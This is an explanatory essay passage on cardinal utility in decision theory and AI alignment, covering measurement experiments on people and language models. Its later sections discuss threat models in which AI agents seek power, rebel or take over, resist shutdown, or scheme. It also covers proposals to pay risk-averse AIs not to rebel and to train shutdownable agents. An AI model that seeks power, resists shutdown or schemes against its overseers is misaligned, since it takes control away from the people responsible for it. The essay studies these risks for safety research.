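Suppose a delivery van is looking for a parking space. The quality of each space is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the van loses 2 points for each space it looks at. If it takes the first space of at least 80, it looks at five on average and gets an average quality of 90, for a net value of 80. This is the best it can do on average. If it already has a space of 80, another look has a 20% chance of finding a better one, by 10 points on average, so the expected gain of 2 points equals the 2 points lost by looking.

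Defenders can therefore treat satisficing as a way of maximising when searching is costly. They can also argue that the choice of standard needs a justification. A van with a standard of 95 would have a net value of only 57.5, as would one with a standard of 20. Calculating these values requires cardinal numbers for both quality and cost.

Simon answered that people adjust their standards with experience, raising them when good options are easy to find and lowering them when they are not. This is an advantage in an unfamiliar city, where the van lacks the information about spaces that it would need to calculate the best standard. Even with full information, exact maximisation can be infeasible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that for many utility functions no agent can efficiently compute choices that satisfy the axioms. So Simon was right that a practical agent often needs a rule that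 does not calculate utilities, but its designer may still need utilities to judge the rule.

### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a broader criticism of what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act according to human values). On this approach, people roughly maximise a utility function, rational agents ought to do so, and an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user or the combined preferences of many people.

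One argument against a single cardinal utility is that preferences are not basic. People prefer things for reasons, such as that one answer is more honest or more helpful than another. A preference records which option someone favours but not why, so it may be a poor guide to what they would want in a new situation. On this view, people judge the options separately by each of their own values, combine these judgements where they can, and then decide. Sometimes they cannot combine the judgements, and their preferences remain incomplete.

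Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should meet standards appropriate to their social role, which the people affected should agree on. A good general-purpose assistant, for example, would help its user make an informed choice between options that are hard to compare, without assuming that it knows what she values or which option is best. It would also avoid manipulating her values, and might refuse to help her harm someone.

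They believe developers already do something like this. When developers ask people to compare two responses, they usually ask which is more helpful or less harmful, not which the person would enjoy more. The answers are evidence about a standard, even though developers call them preferences.

This is a good account of what the comparisons measure, but standards can also conflict. For example, a detailed answer about drug doses may be both more helpful and more dangerous. Wang objects that experts could agree completely on the standards for a role and still find that no exact weighting of them is correct. Wang also thinks preference data will remain important because there is so much of it, and because many alternatives rely on experts and are therefore less democratic.

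A defender of utility could accept most of the proposal and train a system to maximise a score for how well it meets the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not object to this for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade off their values, but they do object to a single score that covers everything an assistant does. An assistant that adds up its scores across all its conversations has an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. They suggest giving the assistant complete preferences within each context but none between contexts, though they admit it is unclear how to build this at scale.

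In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment to see how common the preferentist approach is. They found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. They also question the finding in *Utility Engineering* that language models increasingly behave as if they had utility functions. They think this behaviour is unsurprising because developers train the models with methods based on rational choice theory.

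Their percentages probably overstate how widespread the approach is, because they found the papers by searching for work that cited four influential papers. At least three of those four are about training models on human feedback, which usually involves maximising a reward.

Smart and colleagues also associate utility maximisation with monism, the view that there is only one basic kind of value, which strong monists measure on a cardinal scale. But their annotators agreed on whether a paper was monist or pluralist only 54% of the time, compared with 84% for whether it used utility maximisation. The association is also looser than they suggest. A traveller who cares about both architecture and price, and always gives them equal weight, has two values and one cardinal utility function. She must have settled how to trade one against the other, which she can do without thinking they are the same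 thing.

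## Whether the different methods measure the same utility

A traveller who has decided how to trade architecture against price has a single ranking of her holidays, but may still have several cardinal utility functions. Her preferences over gambles, her preferences over dates, the strengths of her preferences and the frequencies of her choices each give a separate scale. If she is consistent, all four scales rank her holidays in the same order, but the relative sizes of the gaps between holidays can differ.

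Suppose a person rates three holidays 0, 50 and 100 for strength of preference, but chooses among gambles as if their utilities were the square roots of these numbers, 0, 7.07 and 10. If we rescale both sets of numbers so that the best holiday is 1, the middle one is 0.5 on the first scale and 0.71 on the second. An assistant that maximized the expected value of her ratings would give up the middle holiday for a 60% chance of the best one and a 40% chance of the worst. She would object, because the gamble's expected utility on the second scale is only 0.6.

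The other two methods could give two more answers:

| Method | Her answer | Middle holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | Going from worst to middle is as big an improvement as going from middle to best | 0.50 |
| Dates | Five years of the middle holiday are as good as three years of the best and two of the worst | 0.60 |
| Choice frequencies | She picks the middle over the worst 88% of the time, and the best over the middle 73% of the time | 0.67 |
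| Gambles | The middle holiday is as good as a 71% chance of the best | 0.71 |

These answers don't contradict each other. Each method's axioms only require her to answer that method's questions consistently, so she can satisfy all four sets of axioms and still have four different utility scales.

### The missing condition

Maurice Allais argued for decades that if someone has a vNM utility function at all, it must be the same as her strength-of-preference function, and he published several proofs. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, reject one of these proofs and identify the condition it needs, which is that an outcome exactly as good as a coin toss between two others must also lie halfway between them in strength of preference.

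If both functions exist and every gamble has a sure outcome that is exactly as good, the two scales are the same, apart from the zero and the unit, if and only if the midpoint condition holds. We can set both scales so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. The outcome that is as good as a coin toss between them then has a vNM utility of ½ and, by the midpoint condition, a strength of ½. The outcome that is as good as a coin toss between that one and the best gets ¾ on both scales. We can keep halving the gaps until any other outcome lies between two points that are as close together as we like, so it must have the same value on both scales. The traveller's preferences fail the condition at the first step, because a coin toss between her best and worst holidays is only as good as a holiday with a strength of 25.

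The midpoint condition is not enough to show that the two scales match when there are only a few outcomes. Suppose four outcomes have vNM utilities of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and preference strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. No outcome is exactly as good as a coin toss between two others, so the condition never applies, but the scales differ. Bouyssou and Vansnick then need a stronger condition that covers coin tosses between any two pairs of outcomes. An experimenter who tests only a few outcomes could therefore find no violations of the midpoint condition even though the scales differ.

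They also examine a weaker condition that Allais and David Bell proposed. Suppose every prize in a gamble improves by the same amount in strength of preference. The sure outcome that is as good as the gamble should then improve by that amount too. The traveller's square roots violate this. She values a coin toss between 0 and 100 at 25, but would value one between 100 and 200 at about 146 rather than 125. Allais claimed that the condition makes the two scales identical. In fact it also allows an exponential relationship, which for a cautious person is

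u = −e^(−γv),

where v is strength of preference, u is vNM utility and γ is positive, up to the usual choice of zero and unit. A γ of about 0.018 would put the middle holiday at 0.71. On this account, γ measures her aversion to risk itself, separately from how much she likes each holiday.

Bouyssou and Vansnick doubt that a rational person has much reason to have two scales. She might say that she wants to avoid regret, disappointment or risk. But all the theories they knew of that represent such feelings conflict with the vNM axioms, so someone who accepts the axioms can't easily use those feelings to explain why her scales differ. They conclude that the midpoint condition requires little more than the axioms do. This is a reasonable challenge to a person, but the axioms do permit the traveller's caution. A machine also needs no psychological explanation, since its designer can program it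 to average the square roots.

### Experiments on people

Moscati (2016) describes two early laboratory experiments that measured the utility of money, one by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee in 1948–49 and the other by Davidson, Suppes and Siegel in 1954. Both groups concluded that their results supported expected utility theory and that utility was measurable.

The scepticism that Moscati dates to the mid-1970s had a lot to do with conflicting results within a single method. An experimenter can fix a gamble and look for the sure sum that a person finds equally good, or fix the sure sum and adjust the gamble's probability until the person finds the two equally good. If people maximise expected utility, both procedures should give the same utility curve. Between 1974 and 1985, Uday Karmarkar, Richard de Neufville, Paul Schoemaker and others found that procedures that should have agreed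 gave different utilities.

Bouyssou and Vansnick review experiments that measured both vNM utility, using gambles, and strength of preference in the same people, for example by asking them to rate outcomes directly or to find the point halfway between two sums. Most found large differences, which participants attributed to risk when asked. But Mark McCord and de Neufville noted in 1983 that these differences were about as large as those between two vNM functions measured by different procedures. This makes it hard to conclude from the experiments that vNM utility and strength of preference are different quantities.

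Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, avoided introspection by comparing choices under risk with choices over time. For risk, they found the sure sum that each student considered as good as a gamble. For time, they found the sum today that was as good as one payment today and another later. They ran the experiment twice:

| | Rotterdam | Paris |
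|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 65 | 50 |
| Largest sum | €1,000 for risk, €500 for time | €200 for both |
| Chance of the larger prize | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Delay | one year | six months |
| Payment | hypothetical | a 1 in 20 chance of playing one question about gains for real |

Abdellaoui and colleagues do not assume that people weight outcomes by their probabilities. In Paris, the median student valued a ¼ chance of €200, and otherwise €100, at €129, slightly more than the average payoff of €125. The typical student treated the ¼ chance as if it were about 0.38. If utility were equal to money, that weight would make the gamble worth €138, so the utility curve must be concave to bring the value down to €129. The delay never changed within an experiment, so the researchers needed only one weight for later gains and did not have to assume a particular form of discounting.

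For gains, utility was clearly curved under risk and almost straight over time. On a scale where €0 has a utility of 0 and €200 has a utility of 1, €100 had an estimated utility of 0.69 under risk and 0.49 over time in Paris. In Rotterdam, half the largest sum had a utility of 0.61 under risk and 0.50 over time. For losses, the two curves also differed in Rotterdam, but they had about the same curvature in Paris.

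The comparison between individuals is stronger evidence against a single utility. If the same utility determined both kinds of choice, we would expect students with more curved utility under risk to have more curved utility over time. But the correlation for gains was 0.14 in Rotterdam and −0.04 in Paris, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Measurement error probably doesn't explain all of this, because when Abdellaoui and colleagues used additional questions to re-estimate the Paris students' curves for utility over time, the new estimates correlated at 0.56 with the old ones.

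The time curves may be straight for other reasons. Someone who gets €50 now and €100 later gets both sums, so she may simply add them up. Abdellaoui and colleagues removed the students who seemed to do this and reached the same conclusions. People can also save and borrow, so they may receive money on one date and enjoy it on another. A test with concerts or meals instead of money would be better, but harder to run.

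Estimates of utility over time also depend on the procedure. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger reported in 2012 that people have different utility functions for certain and risky payments over time. Their subjects divided a budget between an earlier and a later date. *On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk* (2013) reports that the effect disappeared when subjects chose from a list of prices instead, and shrank by half when a single lottery determined both payments rather than a separate lottery for each. With separate lotteries, splitting the money reduces the chance of ending up with nothing, so some of the apparent difference in utility came from hedging.

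### Choice frequencies against lotteries in language models

Methods are easier to compare on a language model, because it can answer thousands of questions and does not remember its previous answers unless someone includes them in the prompt. *Utility Engineering* presented pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 to 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of Llama and Qwen. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers generally asked each question ten times, presented the options in both orders, and fitted Thurstone's curve to the choice rates. The most capable models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes.

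The researchers then added lotteries to the list, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from how often a model chose it over other options, and compared this with the average utility of its prizes. This tests whether two methods agree, because the choice rates determine the gaps between utilities, and the lotteries check whether averaging utilities with those gaps gives the right value for a lottery.

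For example, suppose σ is 1 in Thurstone's formula and a model chooses $100 over nothing 98% of the time, which implies a utility gap of about 2. The coin toss should then have a utility of 1, so the model should choose it over nothing 84% of the time. If the model chooses it 93% of the time, the formula gives the coin toss a utility of 1.5, and the methods disagree. This test is the midpoint condition with choice rates in place of strength of preference.

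The mean absolute error, here the average gap between a lottery's utility and the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, fell as models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It also fell with MMLU score for implicit lotteries, where the question gives no probabilities, with a correlation of −0.68. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average utility of the possible candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

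A further test used 20 short scenarios with two starting points and two possible endings, such as working hard or not, followed by a promotion or no promotion. If one starting point leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time, the utilities of the starting points should be 70% and 20% of the way from the utility of the bad ending to that of the good one. More capable models came closer to this pattern. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that working hard made promotion less likely, the fit was much worse. This suggests that the models' utilities reflect what the models expect to happen, at least in familiar situations.

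These results are better evidence for a cardinal scale than consistent rankings would be, but they have several weaknesses. An error that falls can still be large, and we would need to know how well other rules predict the same choices. Under almost any sensible rule, the utility of a lottery should lie between those of its best and worst prizes, so if the prizes have similar utilities, as the possible candidates of one party may, many rules will predict nearly the same number. With cash prizes, a capable model can also calculate the expected payoff, so its answers may reflect arithmetic.

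The choice rates are also a problem. When a model had no clear preference, it often picked the same letter whichever option the letter stood for. GPT-4o favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". The researchers interpret this as indifference, and averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. But if a model always picks the option it prefers, and always picks "A" when it has no preference, its averaged choice rates can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. As noted earlier, such rates reveal only the order of the utilities. More capable models were also more decisive, so their choice rates may contain less information about the size of the differences between utilities, even though these models appear to do better on the lottery test.

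Some critics object that the study measured what models say they prefer, not what they do. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the two ways of asking give consistent answers, but an agent's actions might still follow a different scale.

Some of the paper's findings don't depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities. Its exchange rates, such as GPT-4o's willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, describe which quantities a model treats as equally good. Any increasing transformation of the utilities would preserve these equalities, although the paper used a fitted curve to interpolate between quantities. The finding that larger models are more opposed to having strong preferences reversed does depend on gap sizes, because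 it uses the gap between two utilities to measure how strong a preference is.

### Later tests of language models

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models from several families on the four vNM axioms. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they could generate a chain of reasoning before answering, and models without this ability often failed basic consistency tests.

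The researchers then estimated the utility function of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, from choices between a sure sum and a gamble. The model switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. Its utility for money was almost linear, and it treated probabilities nearly at face value. It followed standard theory less closely in other respects, and almost always avoided bets with unknown odds. A model like this might pass the lottery test easily, because it can calculate the same average every time. But its choice rates are mostly near 0% or 100%, so they too are of little use for measuring the gaps between utilities.

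In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios by producing a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers could read the logits, the internal scores that determine the probability of each letter. The difference between two logits is the utility gap in the Bradley–Terry model, so they did not have to estimate the gap from repeated choices.

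All twelve models preferred portfolios with a higher return and less risk, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not. In one test, they added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in every respect. This should not affect how strongly a model prefers one of the original two, but it did for every model. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.12 for Gemma 4. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in the logit gap, enough to turn an even split into a 94% preference. If a useless third option can change the gap this much, the gap is not yet a fixed quantity that we can compare with another method's results.

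Their estimates of attitudes to risk are more favourable to a common scale. They gave each portfolio a utility of

V = μ − βR,

where μ is the average return, R is the average squared return and β measures risk aversion. Because μ and R are both averages over the possible returns, V is an expected utility. In the seven open models, this formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in logit gaps, after a correction for the models' preference for a particular letter. If the logits had followed some strongly curved transformation of V, the models would have ranked the portfolios the same way, but the formula would probably have fitted worse. So within this narrow set of options, choice rates and expected utility seem to give similar gaps. The models saw only averages and standard deviations, however, and never an explicit lottery.

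All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. A model with β above 0.0057 should prefer a portfolio with an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% to one with an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. By these estimates, GPT-4o (β = 0.007) would choose the safer portfolio and GPT-4o mini (β = 0.004) the riskier one. The effect of a unit of V on the logits varied much more than β did, by a factor of almost 40, so raw logit gaps are not comparable between models.

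Qwen3-4B was nearly neutral about risk, while these models were not. This is only suggestive evidence that reasoning makes models neutral about risk, because the two studies used different models and questions. Neither study measured strength of preference separately from choice, and none of the three studies covers the strongest models now available.

### What would settle the question

A better experiment would measure the same agent by all four methods, using many outcomes that are not sums of money. It would apply each method twice, with different procedures. If results from different methods agreed about as closely as the two results from each method, the simplest explanation would be that all four methods measure the same quantity. The experiment should also include gambles for which averaging, worst-case reasoning and other plausible rules give clearly different predictions.

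Disagreement between the methods would be harder to interpret. Whenever two scales rank outcomes in the same order, some increasing function converts one into the other. A defender of a single utility can therefore always say that the traveller has one scale for how much she likes holidays, and a separate attitude to risk that transforms this scale when she gambles.

The exponential formula makes this claim testable. Researchers could measure the traveller's strengths of preference for holidays and for flats on a common scale, and estimate γ from her gambles on holidays alone. If the same γ predicts her gambles on flats, then one underlying quantity and one attitude to risk explain both. If she needs a different curve for each kind of outcome, the common quantity explains little. A single γ may not be enough, because Abdellaoui and colleagues could infer almost nothing about the Rotterdam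 and Paris students' choices over time from the curvature of their choices under risk.

Researchers can also study a language model's internal activity. *Utility Engineering* trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict an outcome's utility from this activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the activity contains information about utility, but not that the model uses it to choose. Researchers could change the activity that a probe reads and check whether the model's choices between gambles, its choices about timing and its comparisons of improvements all shift by the amounts that a single utility scale predicts.

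Researchers could also try to change one scale without changing the others. Tak and colleagues made Qwen3-4B more cautious by adding a pattern associated with fear to its internal activity, which made its utility for money more curved. They did not test whether this also changed how the model compared sure improvements. If it changed only the model's choices between gambles, then risk-based utility and strength of preference would be separate quantities in that model, even if they had matched closely before.

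## What each justification makes an artificial agent pursue

Even if all the methods of measurement gave the same scale, the justifications would still differ on what an agent should pursue. On the welfare view, the agent should raise people's welfare, and on the growth view, it should make some quantity grow as fast as possible in the long run. The vNM axioms, the exploitation argument and the theorems about rewards only require an agent to pursue its goals consistently, whatever they are. Methods based on strength of preference or choice frequencies take the goal from the people who answer the questions, so the designer chooses it indirectly by choosing whom to ask.

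### One choice, five agents

Suppose an agent with nothing can have 50 units of some resource for sure, or an even chance of 10 or 200. Here is how five agents choose, and how they would choose if they already had 1,000 units:

| Agent | Value of the gamble | Value of the sure 50 | Choice | Choice with 1,000 already |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, x | 105 | 50 | gamble | gamble |
| Logarithmic utility, log x | same as 44.7 for sure | 50 | sure 50 | gamble |
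| Bounded utility, 1 − e^(−x/50) | 0.58 | 0.63 | sure 50 | sure 50 |
| Satisficer with a target of 50 | 0.5 | 1 | sure 50 | indifferent |
| Linear utility with an information cost | 105 | 50 | gamble 75% of the time | gamble 75% of the time |

The satisficer here assigns 1 to any total of at least 50 and 0 to anything less. The last agent has a temperature of 50 and would choose each option half the time if it didn't deliberate, so its odds of gambling are e^(55/50), or about 3 to 1.

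The vNM axioms allow the first four agents but rule out the fifth, at least if we read its choices as its preferences, because it sometimes picks the option with the lower expected utility.

The growth argument selects the logarithm only if the stakes compound. If the agent starts with 50 units and the gamble multiplies its wealth by 0.2 or 4 every round, its wealth typically shrinks by about 11% a round, so it should refuse. If the gamble instead adds 10 or 200 units each round, the agent gains 105 units a round on average and should accept.

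### What the utilities are attached to

The last column of the table shows that the curve alone does not determine an agent's choices. A designer also has to choose the function's domain, which is the set of things it assigns utilities to. If the logarithmic agent's utility depends on its total wealth, it accepts the gamble once it has 1,000 units, because the gamble is then as good as a certain total of about 1,101 and the safe option gives a total of 1,050. If its utility depends only on what it gains from this choice, it refuses the gamble however rich it is.

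The domain of the utility function can also include how the agent gets its results. Suppose a purchasing agent with linear utility must break a contract to take the gamble. If its utility depends only on how much it ends up with, it breaks the contract. If its utility covers whole histories, and the designer subtracts 200 from any history with a breach, the gamble's expected utility is −95 and the agent takes the sure 50. In both cases the agent maximises expected utility and has the same attitude to risk.

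A third possibility is a domain that covers only a limited task, such as filling in today's order form correctly. This restricts the agent's goals, but not necessarily its methods. An agent whose only goal is a correct form might still benefit from taking over more computers to check it, unless the designer also restricts the actions it considers. Restrictions on actions are harder to train than restrictions on results, because a company knows its profit every day but may wait years for a court to decide whether a purchase was legal.

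If the domain of the utility function is unrestricted, any behaviour maximises some utility function. The AI researcher Rohin Shah concluded that the theorems do not imply that an agent will behave as if it has goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history with exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history.

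The essay holds that there is still some pressure towards goals. Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses a connection between satisfying the axioms and having goals. Since the twitching creature already satisfies the axioms, any pressure towards goals has to come from outside them, for instance from training that rewards results.

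Considering only simple goals can make the idea of a goal less empty. Xu and Rivera proposed that behaviour is more goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for a reward that is close to zero in most situations. The twitching creature would probably fail this test, because its reward has to specify every twitch. In randomly generated environments with ten states, behaviour that their classifiers rated as more goal-directed tended to keep more states within reach and stay in one place less. Earlier work had associated both features with seeking power.

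### What remains of the argument for power-seeking

Many AI safety researchers expect capable agents to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests this claim for agents whose goals we know nothing about. Each agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes, and its utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. It has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

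If one path keeps open every result that another does and adds at least one more, a random agent is more likely to take the first path. If the first path extends the range of results in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it. Survival is usually a path of this kind, because an agent that stays switched on can normally get the result of being switched off by doing nothing, and can get other results too.

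An agent may also take risks to gain power. Suppose its best plan has utility 0.6 in its present position and 0.7 in a more powerful one, and a failed attempt to gain that power has utility 0. The agent should make the attempt if the chance of failure is below one in seven.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power predicts what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have one of two powers:

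- It can rule out one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely.
- It can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, and the other three then have a chance of 1/6 each.

An agent that is happy with all but one of the four outcomes should choose the first power, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four should choose the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't tell which power an agent will want without knowing something about its goals.

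The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent in the model would find this attractive, but would not accept every risk or sacrifice to get it. So the argument is strongest for an AI with a good chance of taking over completely, and weaker for one in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things it might want.

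All of this assumes that goals are random, but designers do not pick goals at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues, against older theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, that we learn little about how an agent will behave from knowing what happens under most rearrangements of its values.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to account for training with a theorem that assumes an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Suppose the agent would shut down in some new situation under one of these functions. If we swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, the new function fits the training equally well, but a patient agent will now avoid shutdown. When there are many such states, most of the possible reward functions favour staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting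 the shutdown problem*, replies that training does affect what an agent does in new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good objection to the theorem's assumption, but it does not show that today's training teaches agents to accept shutdown.

Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake, like the purchasing agent that dislikes breaking contracts. If we know nothing about an agent's values, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so this possibility may not change the odds that it seeks power. This reasoning would not apply to a designer who successfully trained the aversion into her agent, because she would know something about its values.

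An agent that cares mainly about outcomes in the wider world, and has no strong objection to the means, has a reason to try to gain power when it is likely to succeed and would lose little by failing. How likely success must be depends on the curvature of the agent's utility function, so some researchers want to choose that curvature for safety.

### Agents that would rather be paid

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to be averse to risk in resources such as money and computing power. The hope is that if an AI turns out to have the wrong goals, its developers can pay it not to rebel. The recommended function is

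u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future pay. The bounded agent in the table has this function, with α = 0.02.

Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it vast resources and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it. Since utility can't exceed 1, rebelling is worth at most 0.5. The AI will cooperate for a payment x if

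0.51 × (1 − e^(−αx)) > 0.5.

With α = 0.01 and wealth in dollars, about $394 is enough, or roughly 10 cents a day. The bounded agent in the table would need about 197 units. An AI with linear utility would want more than 98% of everything it could win.

The deals need only small payments because the agent's utility is bounded. Logarithmic utility is unbounded, so it works badly here, even though it also makes an agent averse to risk. Suppose a successful rebellion would bring 10²⁰ units, and failure or a broken promise would leave the AI with 1. The AI would then want about 40% of the prize in return for not rebelling. A developer who chose logarithmic utility because of the growth argument would therefore get an agent that turns down the gamble in the table but demands a very large bribe.

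The exponential curve has other advantages. As the table shows, the agent's choice does not depend on its wealth, so it does not take more risk as it earns more. Its choice also stays the same when the gamble is repeated. The exponential agent values ten independent rounds at about 436 units, less than the 500 it would get from ten sure payments of 50. The logarithmic agent, starting from nothing, would value the ten rounds at about 1,000 and take them. The exponential agent also satisfies the vNM axioms, so it is immune to the usual money pumps.

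The AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe, which looks strange. Anyone who thinks utility measures welfare or strength of preference might also expect the AI to stop working hard once it had a few hundred dollars, because another dollar would hardly matter to it. Forethought replies that differences in utility reveal only preferences between gambles, so they imply nothing about effort. The proposal relies on this vNM interpretation of utility. If training on gambles also made an AI care less about further pay, the AI would be safe but hard to motivate.

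### Where risk aversion could fail

The proposal fails if the AI thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. If it sees a 52% chance of winning and a 51% chance of being paid, no sum is large enough to persuade it. Forethought accepts this for extremely powerful AIs and hopes to make deals with weaker ones first, including deals in which they reveal their real goals or help with safety research.

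Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because an AI might then prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of being paid $394. With α = 0.01 it would still cooperate, but with α = 1 it would steal. There is more room to lower α than to raise it. If α is 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, the necessary payment rises to about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might still be worth paying for a very capable AI.

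The domain of the risk aversion matters here too. Training an AI to be averse to risk in points that its developers control would be cheaper, but the AI might also care about paperclips and be risk-neutral about them. It could then rebel to get more paperclips, however cautious it was about points. Forethought recommends training AIs to be averse to risk in real resources, because an AI can turn these into whatever it values, and conjectures that this training will also affect the AI's attitude to risk about its final goals.

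An AI that is averse to risks to human welfare could also be dangerous. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because of a tiny chance of a terrible future. At the extreme, it might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. Forethought therefore advises against giving this risk-averse utility function to an AI whose goal is to maximise welfare without constraints. So two of the justifications conflict in practice, because the safest utility curve for resources may be a bad one for the goal that the welfare view gives an agent.

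One commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* worried that training might produce schemers so cautious that they never take a deal. The reply was that a promise of $1,000 with few conditions should get a risk-averse schemer to reveal itself. That seems right for an AI that believes the promise, but an AI that suspects a trap may consider silence the safe option.

### Changing a model that has no utility function

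A designer can't simply write 1 − e^(−αw) into most current agents. According to Tarsney, a user gives a language-model agent an objective in ordinary language, and the agent makes a plan and carries it out, adjusting to feedback. Developers seldom give these agents an explicit utility function, and Forethought expects real AIs to approximate one at best. The experiments so far therefore try to change how a model tends to choose.

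In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, which included statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and the formula with α = 0.01. They gave a description to one copy of a model and trained a second copy, which did not see the description, to answer as the first did. The training prompts were open-ended situations, such as how to allocate computing time for research. The tests mostly offered explicit gambles, and the score was how often the model chose as the exponential agent would.

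After training, two Gemma models did nearly as well as the copies that could see the description, while two Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers changed the format of the questions, for example by embedding the decision in a longer task, the best character-trained Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the original questions. On Gemma, direct training did as well as character training or better.

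On gambles close to the point where the exponential agent is indifferent, the larger Gemma model was always too cautious. It had learned to avoid risk, but not to the degree that the agent's cardinal utility function specifies. Adding worked examples to the description usually made the models worse, and tracing the utility curve in numbers had mixed effects. Telling a model what kind of agent it is worked better than giving it rules for particular situations.

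All four models also became more inclined toward immediate rewards, which could make deals more expensive. If humans can pay for safety research only after five years, an AI that discounts at 10% a year needs about $633 instead of $394, and one that discounts at 50% needs about $3,000. The models' general knowledge hardly changed.

The models answered questions about imaginary money, so the experiment does not show that they would turn down a real chance to take over. Developers can't safely offer that chance in training, so they have to hope that caution about small sums extends to much larger ones.

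Researchers can also change a model's attitude to risk without retraining it. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100, each time comparing the gamble it had last picked with a new one. If the model's choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the gambles it keeps show how strongly it favours each kind. The researchers then looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that predicted these preferences.

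Adding the pattern made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. The test used four gambles, such as a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, including versions with losses and with small probabilities. A pattern derived from words associated with risk and safety had little effect. Zhu and colleagues also report effects on tasks very different from the original gambles, including rating how risky real events are.

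This control is useful, but it does not show whether the steered model has a consistent utility function. If steering also changes the model's estimate of how dangerous an event is, it may be changing the model's beliefs as well as its attitude to risk. To aim at a particular α, researchers would need to check that one value predicts the model's choices across many gambles.

### Agents without a preference about shutdown

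Thornley's other proposal does without a single utility function. It starts from a theorem about an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. As Thorstad explains it, the agent ranks options transitively, plans by working backwards, and has no preference about interfering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

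An agent with complete preferences leaves the shutdown button alone only if it finds the two prospects exactly equally good, and a small bonus added to either would break the tie. A small bonus does not create a preference when the agent has a preferential gap, as with the curator who could not compare a vase with a manuscript. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer collecting three coins before shutdown at noon to collecting two, but have no preference between either outcome and collecting ten coins before shutdown at midnight.

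With some further conditions, such an agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another, so it won't use resources to resist shutdown. Its preferences violate completeness, but as the museum examples showed, that need not make it exploitable.

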